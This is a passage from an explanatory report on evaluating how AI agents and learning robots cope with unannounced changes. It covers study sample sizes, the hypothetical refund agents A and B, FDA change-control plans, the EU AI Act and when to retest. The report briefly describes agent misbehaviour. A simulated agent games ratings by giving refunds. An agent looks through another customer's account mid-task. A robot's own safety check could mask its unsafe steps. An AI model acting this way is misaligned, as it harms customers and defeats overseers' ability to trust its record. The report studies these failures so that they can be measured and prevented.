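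The same measurement would give no warning of a hidden policy change or a new kind of fraud, because these happen suddenly. It also compares an agent with its own past, whereas Cole and colleagues compared different people. To watch one agent for signs of trouble, a shop needs evidence about change over time, like the ecologists'. If it is choosing between two agents, it needs evidence about differences between individuals, like the doctors'.

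### How many systems a study would need

The missing study would need to score many AI systems for adaptivity before release, follow them in real use, and check whether higher-scoring systems had better safety records. The table shows the uncertainty around an observed correlation of 0.5 between score and safety record.

| Systems | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 15 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
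| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

With 15 systems, the result would be compatible with both no relationship and a very strong one. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 30 systems for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show that a small sample of models can mislead. With seven models, two agent-safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random seven-model samples they drew from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model correlation was also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

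Five versions of one company's model don't count as five independent systems. A study should include models from as many developers as possible and report how the result changes when it leaves out each developer in turn.

### How many tasks each system would need

Serious incidents are rare, so researchers also need a lot of work from each system. Suppose they want to tell an incident rate $p_1$ from a higher rate $p_2$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks in each group is about:

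$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

| Incident rates to tell apart | Tasks per group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 2 in 100 | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would need almost eight months to reach 235,000. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, which Waymo's weren't. If incidents always came in batches of seven, as the entries did on that day in May, each group would need about seven times as many tasks, or 1.6 million.

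Testing each system on too few tasks would also make a real correlation look weaker. Suppose systems average one incident per 10,000 tasks, with a standard deviation of half an incident between systems, and the true correlation with adaptivity is 0.5. If each system handles only 10,000 tasks, chance accounts for most of the differences in their incident counts, and the observed correlation would average about 0.22. With 100,000 tasks per system, it would average about 0.42. Adding more systems would make the 0.22 figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.5.

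Researchers could count near misses instead, such as duplicate refunds that staff cancel in time. If these happen in 1% of tasks, 2,300 tasks per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But near misses are another stand-in for harm, and researchers would have to show that systems with more of them also have more serious incidents. Waymo's construction-zone entries were near misses by this definition, yet its rate of injuries was unusually low.

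### What to record

The researchers would have to score each system as its operator will use it, with the same harness and permissions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the harness alone explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety, but the interaction between harness and benchmark explained another 1.5%, so the effect of a harness depended partly on which kind of safety the benchmark measured. If the operator later updates the model or its harness, the researchers should score the new version and count its incidents separately.

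They also need to define an incident before the study starts, and the people who classify incidents shouldn't know the scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent can succeed at a task while doing something dangerous along the way. Final results alone would therefore miss some of the harm. For example, the refund agent might pay the right amount after looking through another customer's account.

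Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that safety depends on whether people can still notice, contain and reverse a system's errors. The study could therefore record how long each error went unnoticed and whether anyone could undo it. If two agents each pay 50 false claims, but staff catch one agent's errors in a day and the other's in three months, the first agent is safer.

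Operators' decisions could distort the result. If a shop gives its most adaptive agent the riskiest claims, that agent may have more incidents than a weaker one that handles only small refunds. If the shop supervises low-scoring agents more closely, they may look safer than they are. The shop could prevent the first problem by assigning requests at random and the second by hiding the scores from supervisors. It could do both only with agents that had already passed its other safety checks.

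### Ruling out competence

A correlation between adaptivity and safety might exist only because capable systems do well on both. Suppose the safety record correlates at 0.5 with adaptivity and at 0.6 with competence, and adaptivity and competence correlate at 0.7. Among equally competent systems, the correlation between adaptivity and safety would be only about 0.14. Researchers would need about 400 systems to detect it reliably, and there may not be that many comparable systems in use.

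Wang, Han and colleagues found that models' scores on tests of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with their success at customer-service tasks. After adjusting for knowledge, they found no detectable link between success and any of three safety scores. But with only 19 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

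An easier way to separate the effects of adaptivity from those of general competence is to compare incident rates in stable weeks with rates in the weeks after a policy change, since adaptivity should matter mainly after something has changed. Suppose high-scoring and low-scoring agents both have one incident per 10,000 tasks in stable weeks, but after a change the high scorers' rate rises to two and the low scorers' to four. That pattern would be good evidence that the score measures something relevant to safety during change. If the low scorers already had twice as many incidents in stable weeks, general competence would be a more likely explanation.

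This comparison needs enough tasks from the weeks after a change. If a tenth of all tasks fall in those weeks, collecting 235,000 of them per group means following about 2.35 million tasks per group. Few shops handle that many refunds, so several would have to pool their records, use the same definition of an incident, and note the date of every policy change.

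## Using adaptivity scores in a release decision

A shop has to decide whether to release an agent before such a study is done. Nobody yet knows how well adaptivity scores predict incidents, so the shop should read the scores as a description of what the agent did in a test. A single number leaves out too much of that description, including whether the agent did anything unsafe while adapting.

### A profile in place of a single score

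The table compares two hypothetical refund agents that the shop tested on the same 20 unannounced policy changes. System A adapts by itself. When System B detects a change, it stops and hands its work to staff until they update System B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal performance | 90% | 90% |
| Size of the drop | 30 points | stops work |
| Recovery time | 50 requests | two days, while staff update it |
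| Final level | 88% | 90% |
| Forgotten | 2 points on delivery claims | nothing |
| Unsafe actions per change | 6 | 0 |

A recovery score would rank A first, since staff do all of B's adapting. Only the last row gives a reason to prefer B, and it should be kept out of any average because averaging can hide rare disasters. The tester should decide before the test what counts as unsafe, such as paying a claim twice or revealing a customer's details.

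Some rows need a second figure. Besides the share of runs that never recovered, the tester should report the number of unsafe actions in the worst run, because an average of six could mean six after every change or 120 after one change and none after the others.

B's zero over 20 changes also doesn't rule out frequent unsafe behaviour. If B acted unsafely after one change in seven, it would still have about a 5% chance of scoring zero. At that rate, with one change a day, B would act unsafely after about 52 changes a year.

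Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a system should get credit for passing a case to a person when it detects that its own reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. This rule favours B, but it would also give a perfect score to an agent that handed over every case. The profile should therefore also show how often B stops when nothing has changed.

### The safety-regression rate

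The four measures that Nguyen and colleagues propose for robots that keep learning make up a similar profile. Their September 2026 survey gives a formula for each. Three of the measures are rates, shown here in simplified form:

$$\eta = \frac{1}{\Delta} \qquad \varphi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\text{best}_k - \text{now}_k) \qquad \sigma = \frac{\text{steps outside the safety limits}}{\text{all steps}}$$

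The adaptation rate, η, is 1/Δ, where Δ is the number of steps the robot needs to get back to within a chosen margin of its old performance. A step is a point at which the robot can update itself, which might come every few hours or months. The forgetting rate, φ, is the average gap between the robot's best past score and its current score on *K* skills it had mastered. The safety-regression rate, σ, is the share of steps at which the robot breaks one of its protected limits. The transient cost is the total performance lost before the robot recovers.

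The adaptation rate, like any recovery time, depends on the target. If each request counts as a step, the first refund agent has a rate of 1/30 with a 10% margin. With a 5% margin, it never reaches its target, so its rate is zero and its transient cost keeps growing the longer it is measured.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest varying how strongly a robot protects its old skills and plotting adaptation against forgetting at each setting. The curve would show how much forgetting a developer has to accept for faster adaptation, and the safety-regression rate shows which settings are too dangerous to use. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that slow recovery can come from a hard change as well as a poor learner, so a fair comparison has to test every robot on the same changes.

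The safety-regression rate has three weaknesses. The number of unsafe steps it implies depends on how often the robot updates, so a rate of 2% means about 7 a year with daily updates and about 175 with hourly ones. The rate also ignores severity, so dropping a box counts the same as injuring someone. And if the safety check that screens the robot's updates also decides which steps count as unsafe, the robot could score zero however it behaves. The tester therefore needs a separate check. The survey proposes these measures without reporting results for any robot.

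### Choosing between A and B

At one policy change a month, A commits 72 unsafe actions a year. At one a day, it commits 2,190.

Suppose the shop gets 200 requests a day and pays staff $1.25 for each one they handle, so a two-day handover costs $500. The table compares yearly costs, leaving out ordinary mistakes and the work of updating B. An unsafe action costs $60 if staff can reverse it, as with most double payments, and $5,000 if they can't, as when the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger.

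| | A, if staff can undo the harm | A, if they can't | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change a month | $4,320 | $360,000 | $6,000 |
| One change a day | $131,400 | about $11 million | $91,250 |

When staff can undo the harm, A is cheaper with monthly changes and B is cheaper with daily ones. A's cost rises 30-fold between the two rows, but B's rises only 15-fold. With a change every day and a two-day handover, B never gets back to work, so staff handle every request and B's cost can't rise further. B is cheaper than A with daily changes only because the shop would be better off without an agent.

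When the harm is permanent, B is the better choice in both rows. The shop may also not want to put a price on such harm, particularly since customers bear much of it, and could set a limit instead. If it accepts an average of one irreversible action a year, it can use A only where conditions change no more than once every six years.

B also needs staff to take over. If a change comes during a holiday, 400 customers might wait two days for an answer. If each delay costs the shop $2, the change costs $800 instead of $500. If an unsafe action costs $100, A costs $600 per change, so B is cheaper only when staff are available.

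A delayed refund is only a nuisance, but some systems can't stop safely. A plane can't stop in flight, and Cruise's car did further harm by pulling over. For such systems, the tester has to count harm during and after the handover before giving B a zero.

The shop could also combine the two designs by letting A keep working after a change but blocking its most dangerous actions until staff have checked it. If five of A's six unsafe actions were large payments, blocking those would leave one unsafe action per change, or 12 a year with monthly changes. Pan and colleagues recommend limits like this, which software outside the agent enforces and the agent can't waive. The block starts in time only if the agent notices the change, so the agent's detection score matters here too.

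### Plans for changing medical devices

The maker of a medical device sold in the United States generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without another review.

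The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, stresses that plans are optional.

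FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks device makers to plan a limited number of specific changes, each with a test and a pass mark set in advance. A maker could plan to retrain a model on new patient data, for example, or to support an additional type of scanner. The guidance also covers devices that update automatically, and suggests that makers set boundaries on those updates. Makers should also say how often updates will happen and whether every device will get the same ones. A maker will probably need a new review if it makes a significant change that is not in the plan or doesn't follow the plan's methods.

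These plans make updates cheaper when the maker foresaw them, but they give a device no credit for coping with something its maker didn't expect. A device that retrained itself after meeting an unfamiliar kind of scan could get an excellent adaptivity score and still be outside its plan. By Chollet's standard, a plan covers only changes that aren't novel. The approach is spreading, though. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans.

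The FDA may make it easier to release adaptive systems in future. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs. Lenz adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make that trade in practice. The discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

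### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rule is broader and less specific. Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", which makers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness under the Act as resilience against disruptions to performance, and finds legal shortcomings in the provisions.

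According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, makers of systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The simulated customer service agent that learned to give refunds for high ratings was in this kind of feedback loop.

Article 15 therefore requires resilience but not learning. A could meet the resilience requirement by recovering and B by handing over, which is close to the fail-safe plan that the article mentions. The part about continued learning only adds a duty, which applies to A. Since the article sets neither a recovery time nor a limit on unsafe actions, a good adaptivity score wouldn't by itself show that a system complies.

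These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which National Law Review says include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. A shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

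Robots that keep learning fit existing rules even less well. Nguyen and colleagues point out that robot safety standards are written for machines whose behaviour is fixed before release. The standards offer no clear way to recertify a robot that has changed through learning, and it isn't settled who is responsible if a robot injures someone through behaviour it learned by itself.

### When to retest a system that has kept learning

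A test result describes the version tested. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every update a system keeps like a repair to a machine, giving it a version number and retesting whatever it affects. They recommend the same for changes to the prompt, tools, permissions or underlying model. The underlying model can change without any action by the shop if its supplier replaces it. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks device makers how they would detect and respond to such updates.

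The rule is hard to apply to an agent that saves a note after every request, because it would need 200 retests a day. The shop can retest before any deliberate change goes live and, in between, at regular intervals. To choose the interval, it can estimate how much harm would build up before the next test:

$$\text{unsafe actions before the next test} \approx \frac{r \times n \times T}{2}$$

Here *r* is the share of requests that a new bad habit affects, *n* is the number of requests a day, and *T* is the number of days between tests. The formula divides by two because the habit will start, on average, halfway between tests. If the habit affects 1% of 200 daily requests, weekly tests would allow an average of about 7 unsafe actions and monthly tests about 30. These averages assume that every test catches the habit, and they triple if each test catches it only half the time.

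An earlier retest is warranted if the agent starts checking fewer orders before it decides, if staff reverse more of its decisions, or if it meets a kind of change that the original test didn't cover. Regulators haven't settled what should trigger a reassessment either. The FDA asked the public that question in September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. Lenz notes that device makers currently have to recheck a product when they change its design, a rule that can miss a system whose performance drifts without any single change.

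A retest should repeat the whole profile. An agent that has learned more since the last test may perform much worse when the rules change, so its earlier performance drop and recovery time may no longer be accurate. The tester should run new rule changes on a copy of the agent, then delete the copy, so that the working agent doesn't learn from the test.

If the agent fails, the shop can restore the last version that passed, provided it kept one. Nguyen and colleagues want people to be able to do this with robots, and also to pause learning and lock critical skills against change. But an older version of A may not know the current refund policy, so restoring it would have the same effect as another unannounced change. A could take another six unsafe actions while it relearned the policy. Staff could prevent this by telling A the policy first or by checking its decisions until it had learned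 it.
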